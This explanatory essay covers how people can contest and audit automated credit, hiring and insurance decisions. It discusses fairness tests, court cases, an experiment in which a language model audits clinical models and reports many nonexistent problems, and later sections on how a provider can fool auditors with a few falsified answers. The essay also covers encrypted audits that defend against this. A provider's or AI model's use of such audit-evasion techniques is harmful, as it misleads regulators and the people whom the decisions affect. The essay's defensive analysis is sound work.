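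Research on explanation methods has paid little attention to what explanations should achieve. *Position* (2026) surveyed 617 machine-learning papers and found that 77% proposed new methods, while only 11% formally defined a goal for explanations. A language model classified the papers and the researchers checked only 25 of its answers by hand, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The law does not set a single goal either. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derived separate requirements from fiduciary duties, the GDPR, and product safety and liability law.

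Górski (2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*) argues that borrowers who are refused credit need a justification as well as a technical explanation. A judge may rely on an expert's opinion but cannot justify a judgment by saying that the expert decided, and Górski expects the same of a bank that relies on a score. The bank should state the facts of the case and the legal and contractual rules that apply, then explain how they support the result. Górski reads the right to an explanation in the revised Consumer Credit Directive as requiring this, and calls technical disclosure a "regulatory fiction" when consumers learn nothing from it.

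This would help Nadia. A statement of the facts would reveal the missing two years, and a statement of the rule would let her dispute whether a recent move should count so heavily against her. But Górski goes too far in dismissing formulas and weights as useless to consumers. Nadia can check a two-line formula herself, and an expert can check a longer one for her. A bank could write a persuasive justification that has little to do with why its model refused her, so she still needs a way to test the reasons it gives.

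### Comparing a similar person

People reasonably expect similar cases to get similar results. Freiesleben and colleagues looked for violations of this expectation in a decision tree, a model that sorts cases using a series of simple questions. They trained it on 800 German credit records and tested it on another 200. The tree refused one applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382, even though a larger loan is normally harder to repay. The researchers had deliberately let the tree grow too complex. It classified 68% of the test cases correctly, while approving everybody would have been correct in roughly 70%. The example therefore illustrates a type of error but doesn't show how common it is among real lenders.

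If the two requests deserve the same answer, the model must be wrong about one of them, but not necessarily the one it refused. Freiesleben and colleagues show this with an artificial example. Each applicant has a number between 0 and 1 that equals their real chance of repaying. The lender wants to accept everyone above 0.5, but its faulty model accepts people between 0.25 and 0.75. The model refuses an applicant at 0.20 and approves a similar one at 0.26. The refused applicant has found a real error, but the error is the other applicant's approval, since both are below 0.5 and should have been refused.

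Some sharp differences are also legitimate. A lender may refuse a 17-year-old and accept an otherwise identical 18-year-old because only the adult can sign a binding contract. Any cut-off separates people who are almost alike, such as applicants who score 499 and 500 with Nadia's lender. A similar person with a better result is therefore a good reason to request a review and a weak reason to reverse the decision. The argument is much stronger if the two files match in every relevant respect, because the difference is then an inconsistency whichever result was right. (Language models can even give different answers on repeated runs of the same file.)

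### Checking whether the stated reason predicts the result

Suppose the lender's letter says that Nadia has not lived at her address for long enough. If that is the reason, changing it should change the result. It does, because one more year at the address brings approval. Keeping it fixed while other facts vary should also leave the result mostly unchanged. Among applicants with 0 years at their address and incomes spread evenly between 30 and 60 thousand, the formula refuses the two-thirds who earn less than 50 thousand and approves the rest. The stated reason is therefore real but incomplete, because income mattered too.

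Researchers use the term "anchor" for a set of conditions that almost guarantees a result. An anchor's precision is the share of nearby cases with the same result, counting only cases that meet its conditions, so the lender's reason has a precision of two-thirds in this group. Even perfect precision would not show that a refusal was right. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a simpler decision tree on the German records, in which a poor current-account status combined with a long loan term led to refusal in all 83 training cases that met both conditions. The same rule refused an applicant whom the data recorded as a good credit risk.

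A stated reason that fails the test is often more informative. If the lender blames Nadia's credit cards and no change to her cards affects the result, the letter may be wrong. She should also try changing several facts together, because when two facts are each enough for a refusal, correcting only one leaves the result unchanged. And she should ask for reasons specific to her case because, as Górski notes, income may carry half the weight in a model overall while credit history decides a particular application.

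### Testing one decision for bias

The same method can test for an unlawful factor. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, published such a test in August 2026. It needs only two queries per case. The tester first scores the applicant as recorded, then changes the protected characteristics, such as sex and race, and their known stand-ins to the values of the advantaged group, and scores the applicant again. With s for the score, x for the original file and x₀ for the altered one, the shift is

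Δ = s(x) − s(x₀)

The test flags the decision if one score falls above the cut-off and the other below it, which means the outcome changed when the tester altered the listed characteristics. It does not flag a large change in score that leaves the applicant on the same side of the cut-off.

Barach tried the test on two public datasets, using models trained for the purpose. One dataset contains US census records, and Barach treated a predicted income above $50,000 as the equivalent of advancing in a hiring process. The test flagged 8.0% of decisions. Only 0.90% of all decisions were refusals that would have become acceptances, so most of the flagged decisions had gone in the applicant's favour.

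In one case the applicant scored 28.1 and was rejected, but would have scored 66.3 with the protected characteristics changed. Barach reports a shift of −38.1 points. The itemised explanation assigns −9.83 points to sex, −7.16 to age and −4.52 to race, a total of about −21.5. The totals differ because the shift comes from the real model, while the explanation comes from a simpler model that approximates it. The applicant could rely on the changed outcome but should not present the three figures as a full account of it.

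Barach also reports that the size of the shift identifies changed decisions far better than group membership does. This is weak evidence for the method, because the same two queries determine both the shift and whether the decision changed. The test has not yet been tried on a commercial hiring system.

The test misses stand-ins that the tester has not listed. If postcode closely tracks race and the tester leaves it unchanged, both queries contain the same postcode, so comparing them cannot reveal its effect. In Barach's experiments, large disparities between groups remained even after every flagged decision was corrected, partly because education and working hours were linked to the protected characteristics. An unflagged decision may therefore still be unfair. A flag also does not settle whether a decision was unlawful, because the law sometimes permits the use of a protected characteristic.

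### When equally accurate models disagree

Nadia's refusal could also be partly due to chance, even if every recorded fact were true. Some of the choices developers make when they train a model are arbitrary, such as the random seed (a number that fixes the random steps in training). Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different results for some individuals. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

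Suppose two models are each wrong about 200 of the same 1,000 applicants. They give different answers whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so if they share k mistakes, they differ on 400 − 2k applicants. That number ranges from 0, if they make the same 200 mistakes, to 400, if they share none. Both models are 80% accurate, yet as many as 40% of applicants could get a different answer depending on which one the lender happened to choose.

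Freiesleben and colleagues turn this into evidence about one person. Suppose the lender repeats its training process 100 times, and 70 of the resulting models refuse Nadia while 30 accept her. 70 models are wrong if she deserved acceptance and 30 are wrong if she deserved refusal, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. The argument assumes that her recorded facts are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used.

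The 30% is a minimum and does not show which answer is right. If all 100 models refused her, the minimum would be zero, but they could still share a fault from the same training data. Freiesleben and colleagues treat disagreement as possible grounds for reversing a decision. That seems too strong for a 95 to 5 split, but a nearly even split is a good reason for a human to decide the case afresh.

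Nadia cannot produce this evidence herself because it requires the lender's training data and methods. The lender could also pick only models that give the same decision, so Freiesleben and colleagues want the lender to draw the models at random and without regard to the applicant's data. Retraining 100 times is feasible for a small credit model but would be far too expensive for a frontier model.

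### Errors that one record cannot reveal

Nadia cannot show from her own file that the score fails to predict repayment. That takes repayment records from many borrowers, and she has none of her own because the lender refused her the loan. She also cannot show that giving points for a long stay at one address disadvantages an ethnic group, since that depends on how the rule affects everyone else. She will usually miss a hidden rule too, because her queries stay close to her own circumstances.

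Her file may reveal the rule the lender applied, but deciding whether 30 points for each year at an address is a lawful or just standard takes legal and moral argument. The file may also fail to show whether a person reviewed her case, and the lender may be unable to fill such gaps. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, point out that the organisation with the duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A lender that buys its scores might have a list of reasons from the provider but no way to check it.

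Every test that reruns the system also assumes that the system has not changed since the decision. If the provider updated the model after refusing Nadia, her queries test the new version. A changed result could then come from the update instead of the corrected fact, and an unchanged result would not prove that the old version would have given the same answer.

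## Testing many decisions for bias and error

Nadia's own file could not show whether the score predicts repayment or whether it disadvantages an ethnic group. Finding out takes hundreds or thousands of results, and the answer can be badly wrong if those results come from an unusual set of people.

### Collecting other people's results

In Europe, many people can each request their own data from companies under Article 15 of the GDPR and then combine the files they receive. Companies answer in different formats, and some answer late. Credit files also rarely record race or disability, so participants have to add that information themselves.

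Campaigners can also ask people to donate records they already have. The German campaign OpenSCHUFA collected copies of SCHUFA credit files this way in 2018. People with a grievance have more reason to donate. Suppose a lender refuses 30% of applicants in each of two groups of 1,000. In the first group, 20% of refused applicants and 10% of accepted ones donate their records. In the second group, 10% of refused and 10% of accepted applicants donate. The donated records show a refusal rate of 46% in the first group (60 of 130) and 30% in the second (30 of 100). The 16-point gap comes entirely from who donated, and a larger campaign with the same donation rates would produce the same gap.

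Testers who create accounts for invented people avoid this problem because they choose every detail. But an invented person has no credit history, so the test may never reach the part of the system that matters. A provider that recognises test accounts could also give them better answers than real applicants get.

In a paired test, two applications match in everything except one characteristic, such as the name at the top of a CV. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used a similar method in a 2004 study. They sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago and assigned the names at random. CVs with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. A name can suggest social class as well as race, which makes such results harder to interpret. Like Barach's test, a paired test also misses any stand-in that the tester leaves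 unchanged.

Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material, can produce every decision from a given period, including decisions about people who never complained. But the material usually arrives years later and contains only what the company chose to record. Confidentiality orders often stop other claimants from using it.

### Measuring the gap between groups

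The simplest measure is the demographic parity gap, also called the statistical parity gap. If a lender approves a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of another, the gap is

|p₁ − p₂|

US agencies adopted a different measure for hiring in 1978. Under the four-fifths rule, they generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The rule uses the ratio of the two rates, so a 10-point gap passes when the rates are 60% and 50% (a ratio of 0.83) but fails when they are 20% and 10% (a ratio of 0.5).

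Passing is weak evidence of fairness. The lender in the first example passes, but it refuses 50% of one group and 40% of the other, so members of the worse-off group are 25% more likely to be refused. The agencies intended the rule as a rough guide to which cases deserved attention. Under their guidelines, smaller differences can also count if they are both statistically and practically significant.

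### How many results are enough

Chance alone will produce some gap in almost any sample. To plan a test, an auditor chooses a significance level, which is the risk of reporting a gap where none exists, and a power, which is the probability of detecting a gap of a given size if it does exist. Common choices are 5% and 80%. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

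The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance level and power. For rates of 60% and 50%, the bracket is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49. Dividing by 0.1² gives 49, and multiplying by about 7.85 gives 385.

| Approval rates | Gap | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 10 points | 0.50 | Fails | About 200 |
| 60% and 45% | 15 points | 0.75 | Fails | About 170 |
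| 60% and 50% | 10 points | 0.83 | Passes | About 385 |
| 52% and 50% | 2 points | 0.96 | Passes | About 9,800 |

The formula squares the gap, so a gap one-fifth the size takes about 25 times as many people. Finding enough people is harder when a group is small. If a group makes up 5% of applicants, an auditor who samples at random needs about 7,700 applications to find 385 of its members.

A test with too few people can easily make a biased system look fair. With 100 people in each group, the test would detect the gap between 60% and 50% only about 30% of the time. A deployer that reports "no significant difference" should therefore also state how large a difference its test could have detected. Running many tests can cause the opposite mistake. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the system treats every group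 alike.

Paired applications can need far fewer results because pairing removes most other differences between applicants. If the system favours the first group in 12% of pairs, favours the second in 2% and gives both the same answer in the rest, about 110 pairs are enough to detect the same 10-point gap.

### Stopping when the evidence is clear

Auditors may have to pay for each query or may face a limit on how many they can send, so it helps to stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, designed a test that does this. The auditor first sets a tolerance, here a gap of 5 points. After each result, the test calculates

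Λ = ln(best fit with a gap above 5 points / best fit with a gap of 5 points or less)

The "best fit" is the highest probability that any pair of approval rates in that range gives to the results so far. If Λ reaches 2.77, the results fit a violation about 16 times better than compliance, and the auditor reports a violation. If Λ falls to −1.56, the auditor reports compliance. Otherwise the auditor keeps testing, up to 4,000 queries.

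The researchers tried the test on neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. One, trained on Californian survey data, gave positive predictions to men and women at rates 9.2 percentage points apart. Over 20 runs, the audit used an average of 2,349 samples with only the decisions, 2,157 with the scores, and 708 with the logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. On a second dataset, where the gap was 17.2 percentage points, it needed 191 samples with decisions and 77 with logits.

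The test needs fewer queries with logits partly because it measures something different. Instead of comparing approval rates, it compares the groups' average logits against a separate threshold, and two groups can have different averages but the same approval rates. On the Californian model, the early-stopping test that used only decisions ran out of queries without an answer in a quarter of runs, while a test that always used 4,000 samples was right every time.

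Raw scores did not reliably help with another standard, equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people who deserve approval (here, those who earn more than $50,000). On a model with an equal-opportunity gap of 7.5 points, the decisions-only test was inconclusive in 16 of 20 runs, and adding raw scores did not solve the problem. Pitsiorlas and colleagues also gave their auditor a random pool of people whose sex and true income were known, which an outside group that relies on volunteers would not have.

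### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, who is over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and was rejected every time, according to Lada, Neal and colleagues (2025), in *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias*. He sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools penalise older applicants. His rejections prove little by themselves. If each application had a 2% chance of success, 100 straight rejections would happen about 13% of the time without any bias. At a 5% chance, they would happen less than 1% of the time. Interpreting his rejections requires knowing how often similar younger applicants succeeded.

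In May 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that the court applied a lenient standard, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explained that courts look more closely after discovery. More than 15,000 people have joined. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reported that in June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California law to continue.

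On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to end the age collective and to refuse separate nationwide classes alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the collective. It also says the case concerns three different features, built by two companies on different data, which each employer switches on and configures for itself. The judge has not ruled, and the hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

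The argument about configuration is right that pooling results across employers can mislead. Suppose one employer advances 80% of all applicants and another advances 20%, and neither treats older people differently. If two-thirds of younger applicants apply to the first employer but only half of older ones do, the pooled rates are 60% for the young and 50% for the old. With a few hundred people in each group, the gap would probably be statistically significant, even though it comes entirely from where people applied. Comparing applicants within each employer, or better still within each vacancy, before combining the results addresses this problem. A group test is therefore still possible, but it needs many more records.

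Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery contains no ages. An expert could try to estimate ages from graduation years, but errors would shrink the measured gap between age groups. If the estimate put 20% of each of two equally large age groups in the wrong group, true rates of 60% and 50% would appear as 58% and 52%, and the number of people per group needed to detect the gap would rise from 385 to about 1,075. Age discrimination is therefore harder to prove when a company doesn't record age, whatever its reason.

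Workday also makes a weaker argument, that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Most job applications end that way at any employer. A more useful test would be whether the gap in outcomes between older and younger applicants is wider at the employers that used the features. A wider gap would point to the software, unless those employers also differed in some other relevant way.

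### Planted flaws in stroke models

Group tests start with a suspicion about a particular group. An auditor who can query a system freely can also search for faults that nobody suspects. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tests how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does this when it has access only to a model's predictions.

They used records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. From 25 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure and neurological symptoms, they trained four kinds of model to predict two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. This gave them eight clean models. They then made three faulty copies of each, with one planted flaw per copy, for a total of 24:

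- In eight copies, the model underestimated the risk for a subgroup of 6% to 13% of patients.
- Another eight reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that being unconscious, for example, lowered the predicted risk.
- The last eight added a sudden step at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

The subgroup flaws and the steps were large. Each changed the log-odds of the predicted risk p, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1, so a subgroup flaw could lower a predicted risk from 30% to about 14%.

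GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. The researchers did not tell it whether a model contained a planted flaw, but its instructions listed the three kinds of problem to report. It could run code that sent the model data on many invented patients at once, within time and size limits, and returned a prediction for each. A typical audit took 16 minutes. The researchers set the rules for judging the reports before the first audit.

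GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs on faulty models, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result rests on 24 models. It found the flaw in 23 of them, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. In the model it missed, the researchers had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder, which was the weakest of the reversed effects. GPT-6 Astra also wrote formulas that closely reproduced the models' predictions, explaining on average 97.6% of the variation in log-odds, compared with 95.9% for a simpler formula fitted by an analyst. Its formulas were long, with a median of 128 terms against the analyst's 42.

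The researchers also wrote a script for the task, and it found all 24 flaws. The comparison is uneven because they knew which flaws they had planted and gave the script a list of established risk factors. Even so, a simple program may be enough for known kinds of error. The experiment does not show whether a language model would find a kind of flaw that nobody had described to it, which is where it would be most useful.

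The false alarms matter more for anyone who wants to rely on such an audit in a dispute. The researchers could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 655 of these (60%) failed a test they had set in advance. They had expected no more than 10% to fail. To pass, a problem had to have an average effect of at least 0.25 log-odds, enough to raise a 30% risk to about 35%. Of the failures, 412 were real effects that were too small to pass, and 79 were effects that held only for some patients. The researchers could not find the other 164 (15% of the checkable reports) in the model at all.

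GPT-6 Astra reported more problems in clean models than in faulty ones, with an average of 17.3 per run against 10.0, and it reported at least one in 21 of 24 clean runs. It nearly always listed the planted flaw first in faulty models, but in 11 of the 24 clean runs the first item described a problem that did not exist, so the first item is not reliable evidence of a serious fault. An expert witness should therefore confirm each reported problem with new queries before showing it to a court.

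The experiment also shows why queries alone cannot reveal an invalid prediction. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models. Only 11% held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of factors. GPT-6 Astra had described what the models had learned, but much of that was noise, which only data on real patients' outcomes could show.

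An affected person has far less access than GPT-6 Astra had. Nadia has one refusal and perhaps a score. She may not know what facts the model uses, cannot submit thousands of invented applications, and can't be sure the model will stay the same while she tests it. Liu and Yang's auditor knew the full list of inputs, the type of model and the population it came from, and it received exact numerical predictions from a system that never changed. Regulators might be able to demand this access, and a deployer that licenses the model might already have it.

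Even with this access, an auditor would often miss a hidden rule. If a rule affects one file in 10,000, then 1,000 random queries have less than a 10% chance of triggering it, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 30,000. Targeted queries can do better when the auditor has some idea where to look, but they are unlikely to find a rule that depends on one particular former address.

### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

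Parties sometimes disagree about whether a system is fair even when they all have its results. The best-known example is COMPAS, the risk score that the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered in *State v. Loomis*. In May 2016, Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. They obtained the scores through a public records request and checked which of the people scored were charged with a new crime within two years.

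| Rating and what followed | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, charged again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not charged again | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, charged again | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not charged again | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not charged again, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk (805 of 1,795), but only 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488). ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants.

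Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that July that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely it is to be right. In ProPublica's figures, 63% of the Black defendants rated higher risk were charged again (1,369 of 2,174), as were 59% of the white defendants rated higher risk (505 of 854). A high score was therefore about equally likely to be right for both groups.

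Both calculations are correct. They differ because 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones were charged again. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 how the measures are linked. Let b be the share of a group that is charged again, v the share of higher-risk ratings that prove right, and t the share of people charged again whom the score had rated higher risk. The share of people wrongly rated higher risk, among those not charged again, must then be

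b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × t

Suppose that in two groups of 1,000 people each, 60% of the people a score flags are charged again, and the score flags 60% of the people who are charged again. In the first group, 500 people are charged again. The score flags 300 of them and 200 others, so it wrongly flags 40% of the 500 who are not charged again. In the second group, 400 people are charged again. The score flags 240 of them and 160 others, so it wrongly flags 27% of the 600 who are not charged again. If the share of people charged again differs between groups, an imperfect score cannot make all three of these percentages equal across the groups.

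More results would not settle this argument, because it is about which mistakes should matter in law. ProPublica's measure seems more relevant to a defendant who faces detention because of a false alarm, and Northpointe's to a judge deciding how much to trust a score. The choice of measure can matter a great deal. Pitsiorlas and colleagues included a model trained to give men and women positive predictions at similar rates. On one dataset, those rates differed by only 0.4 points (the demographic parity gap), but the equal-opportunity gap, which compares true positive rates, was 32 points. Someone contesting a decision should name the standard first and explain why it applies, instead of choosing whichever measure gives the largest gap.

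Both COMPAS measures also use new charges to determine who reoffended. Charges depend on where the police patrol and whom they stop, so the outcome data may be biased. Lenders, by contrast, never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

### What successful appeals prove

Appeals can mislead, even though they seem to fill this gap by having somebody look at the refused case again. The clearest example is the lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care they should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026). The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for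 nearly a year of care until he died.

The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the tool has a 90% error rate and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Potter explains that the 90% figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies both allegations. The company has also said that medical directors, not AI, make the coverage decisions, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*.

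Suppose both of the plaintiffs' figures are right. Out of 100,000 denials, 200 lead to an appeal and 180 of those succeed. Nobody has reviewed the other 99,800. If all of them were correct, the tool's error rate would be 180 in 100,000, or 0.18%. If all of them were wrong, it would be 99,980 in 100,000, or 99.98%. In general, if a share a of people appeal and a share r of them win, the error rate lies between

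a × r and 1 − a × (1 − r)

Even this wide range assumes that every appeal reached the right result. An appeal may succeed because the doctor sent new records, and the first decision may have been reasonable without them. The people who appeal also don't represent everybody else. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high for the whole group. But the sickest patients and those without family to help may have strong cases and never appeal. An insurer can also change the reversal rate without changing the tool, for example by giving in quickly to anyone who hires a lawyer.

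The 0.2% figure is doubtful here. Healthcare Dive traces it to an analysis of 2021 denials by the health policy organisation KFF, which appears to have covered insurance bought through the HealthCare.gov marketplace. Lokken had Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance for older people. Potter reports that across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of denied requests for advance approval of care and won more than 80% of those appeals. Taking 12% and 80% gives a possible error rate between 9.6% and 97.6%. That range is still very wide, but if those appeals were decided correctly, at least about one denial in ten was wrong.

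A better test would be for independent doctors to review a random sample of all denials, including those that nobody appealed. With 400 cases, they could estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points. This would cost far less than a trial, and the insurer already has the files. Without such a review, a high reversal rate justifies an investigation but is a poor estimate of how often the tool is wrong.

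Comparing denials before and after a tool is introduced gives another clue. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase does not show how many of the new denials were wrong. It also does not show whether the software caused them, because naviHealth's staff and policies arrived at the same time.

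The remaining claims concern UnitedHealth's promise that physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the judge ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, why it was built and whether it was meant to replace doctors' judgment. She also ordered it to hand over its AI review board's communications about the tool, but not the tool's data, rules or source code, because she was not persuaded that the contract claims required them. Her order seems right for this case. Internal documents that Potter describes set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the tool's estimate, and staff who missed it risked discipline. That target is better evidence of whether doctors were free to disagree than the code would be. Plaintiffs who wanted to prove that the predictions were invalid would have a much stronger case for seeing the data and rules.

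No court has yet ruled on whether UnitedHealth broke its promises, and the case has not been certified as a class action. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs to seek certification and a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because the *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and required both sides to propose a new timetable for the remaining steps.

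## Checking that the tested system is the one that decides

Anyone who tests a system by querying it assumes that real applicants get the same answers. Liu and Yang could rely on this because they ran the stroke models themselves. An auditor who queries a lender's system from outside can't be sure of it, because the lender may recognise the audit and answer it differently, update the model after the audit, or run another model under the same name.

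The tested system can differ from the one that decides without any dishonesty. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) recount in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that infrastructure bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models in 2025 and went undetected for weeks. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An auditor whose queries all fell among the other 84% would have found nothing wrong.

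### Meta and the Japanese regulators

In 2024 Japanese regulators were unhappy about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, some of which used fake celebrity endorsements. Meta, which owns both platforms, feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff realised that the regulators were judging its progress by searching the Ad Library, Meta's public database of ads.

Meta's staff then worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scam ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described this in a December 2025 report, based on internal documents, that appears on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, the aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, staff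 reported finding fewer than 100 of these ads in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not introduce the verification rule. Meta added the method to a "general global playbook" that it has used in the United States, Europe, India and elsewhere.

Meta's spokesperson replied that this was not misleading because the deleted ads disappeared from the platforms as well as from the library. They did, but the regulators were using their searches as a sample of all ads, and the sample stopped being representative once Meta cleaned up those searches first. A lender could mislead auditors in the same way by giving a careful human review only to applications that it suspects come from testers. The auditors would receive genuine decisions, but those decisions would not reflect how the lender treats other applicants.

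The European Commission has since reached a preliminary view that Meta broke EU law by failing to protect users from scam ads, Smalley reported in *European Commission* (2026). The Commission's press release focused on how Meta assessed and reduced the risk. Meta can respond before a final decision.

### How few false answers can hide a gap

A provider that knows which queries belong to an audit may need to falsify very few answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculated the minimum number for the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' approval rates, in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*.

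Suppose an audit covers n₁ people from one group and n₀ from another, and the first group's approval rate is higher by d. Changing one approval to a refusal in the first group lowers its rate by 1/n₁. Changing one refusal to an approval in the second group raises its rate by 1/n₀. One false answer therefore narrows the gap by at most 1/n_min, where n_min is the size of the smaller group. If the auditor tolerates a gap of ε, the provider has to narrow the gap by d − ε, so the number of false answers, m, must be at least

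m ≥ (d − ε) × n_min

With 400 queries split evenly, n_min is 200. Hiding one percentage point of excess gap takes 0.01 × 200 = 2 false answers, and hiding ten points takes 20. A lender that approves 120 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women could hide the ten-point gap by reporting 20 refused women as approved. Cheating is easier when one group is small. If women made up only 40 of the 400 cases, four false answers could hide ten points.

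The auditor can try to catch this by including check queries whose true answers are already known. Let k be the number of check queries, n the size of the audit, and q the probability that the provider cannot tell a check query from the others. Each check query then has a chance of qm/n of exposing a false answer. The chance that all k of them miss is (1 − qm/n)^k, so the probability of detection is

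1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

| False answers among 400 | Excess gap hidden | 10 check queries (q = 1) | 50 check queries (q = 1) | 50 check queries (q = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 point | 5% | 22% | 12% |
| 20 | 10 points | 40% | 92% | 72% |

Fifty check queries are likely to expose a large deception but not a small one. An auditor who cares mainly about large gaps can tolerate this, but a provider whose true gap is just above the legal limit can fake compliance with little risk of being caught.

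Godinot and colleagues suggest finding the true answers by querying the provider's public service as an ordinary user would. The auditor could also use past decisions. If Nadia and other applicants shared their records, the audit should reproduce their results, unless the system has changed since. The lender might recognise a past applicant's file and repeat the original answer. The auditor could prevent this by using only past applicants in the audit, because the lender could not tell which of them had shared their records.

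### Hiding the queries from the provider

Godinot and colleagues also designed an audit in which the provider never learns which answers count:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of cases, say 2,000 applicants, that resembles the people the system really judges.
2. The provider runs its system on all 2,000 and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a short fingerprint of the table, which reveals none of the answers but would expose any later change to them.
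3. The auditor secretly picks 400 of the cases at random, along with some check queries from the same set.
4. For each case, the auditor sends an encrypted request. In essence, this is a list with a 1 at the wanted position and a 0 everywhere else, encrypted so that the provider cannot tell them apart. The provider multiplies each entry by the corresponding answer and adds up the results, without decrypting anything.
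5. The auditor decrypts the total. All the other answers were multiplied by 0, so only the wanted one remains. A cryptographic proof confirms that it came from the table the provider fingerprinted.
6. The auditor calculates the gap and compares the check queries with their known answers.

Cryptographers call steps 4 and 5 private information retrieval. Fetching one answer took about a millisecond from the smallest table the researchers tried and under four seconds from an eight-gigabyte table. The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit of the same size, which weakens any objection based on trade secrecy.

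The provider now has to falsify answers across all 2,000 cases. The larger number alone doesn't make detection more likely, because the chance of detection depends on the share of answers that are false. Suppose the true gap is 15 points, the tolerance is 5 and the groups are equal in size. In an ordinary audit, 20 false answers out of 400 (5%) guarantee a pass. In the hidden audit, 100 out of 2,000 (also 5%) bring the gap in the full table down to exactly 5 points, but the auditor's random sample may show a larger gap, so the provider has only about an even chance of passing. To improve its odds, it must falsify more. Removing the gap entirely would take 150 false answers (7.5%), and ten check queries would then catch the provider 54% of the time, compared with 40% when 5% of answers are false.

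Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for seven combinations of dataset and protected characteristic, and the hidden audit roughly doubled the chance of detection. On the COMPAS data, with race as the characteristic and 50 check queries, the chance rose from 68% to 90%. The doubling depends on the assumption that the provider falsifies enough answers to remove the whole gap in the hidden audit, but only enough to remove half of it in the ordinary audit. A provider willing to accept an even chance of passing the hidden audit would be no easier to catch than in the ordinary one. The method also did little where one group was very small. On a collection of social media posts in which the smaller group made up 8% of cases, the chance of detection with 50 check queries rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

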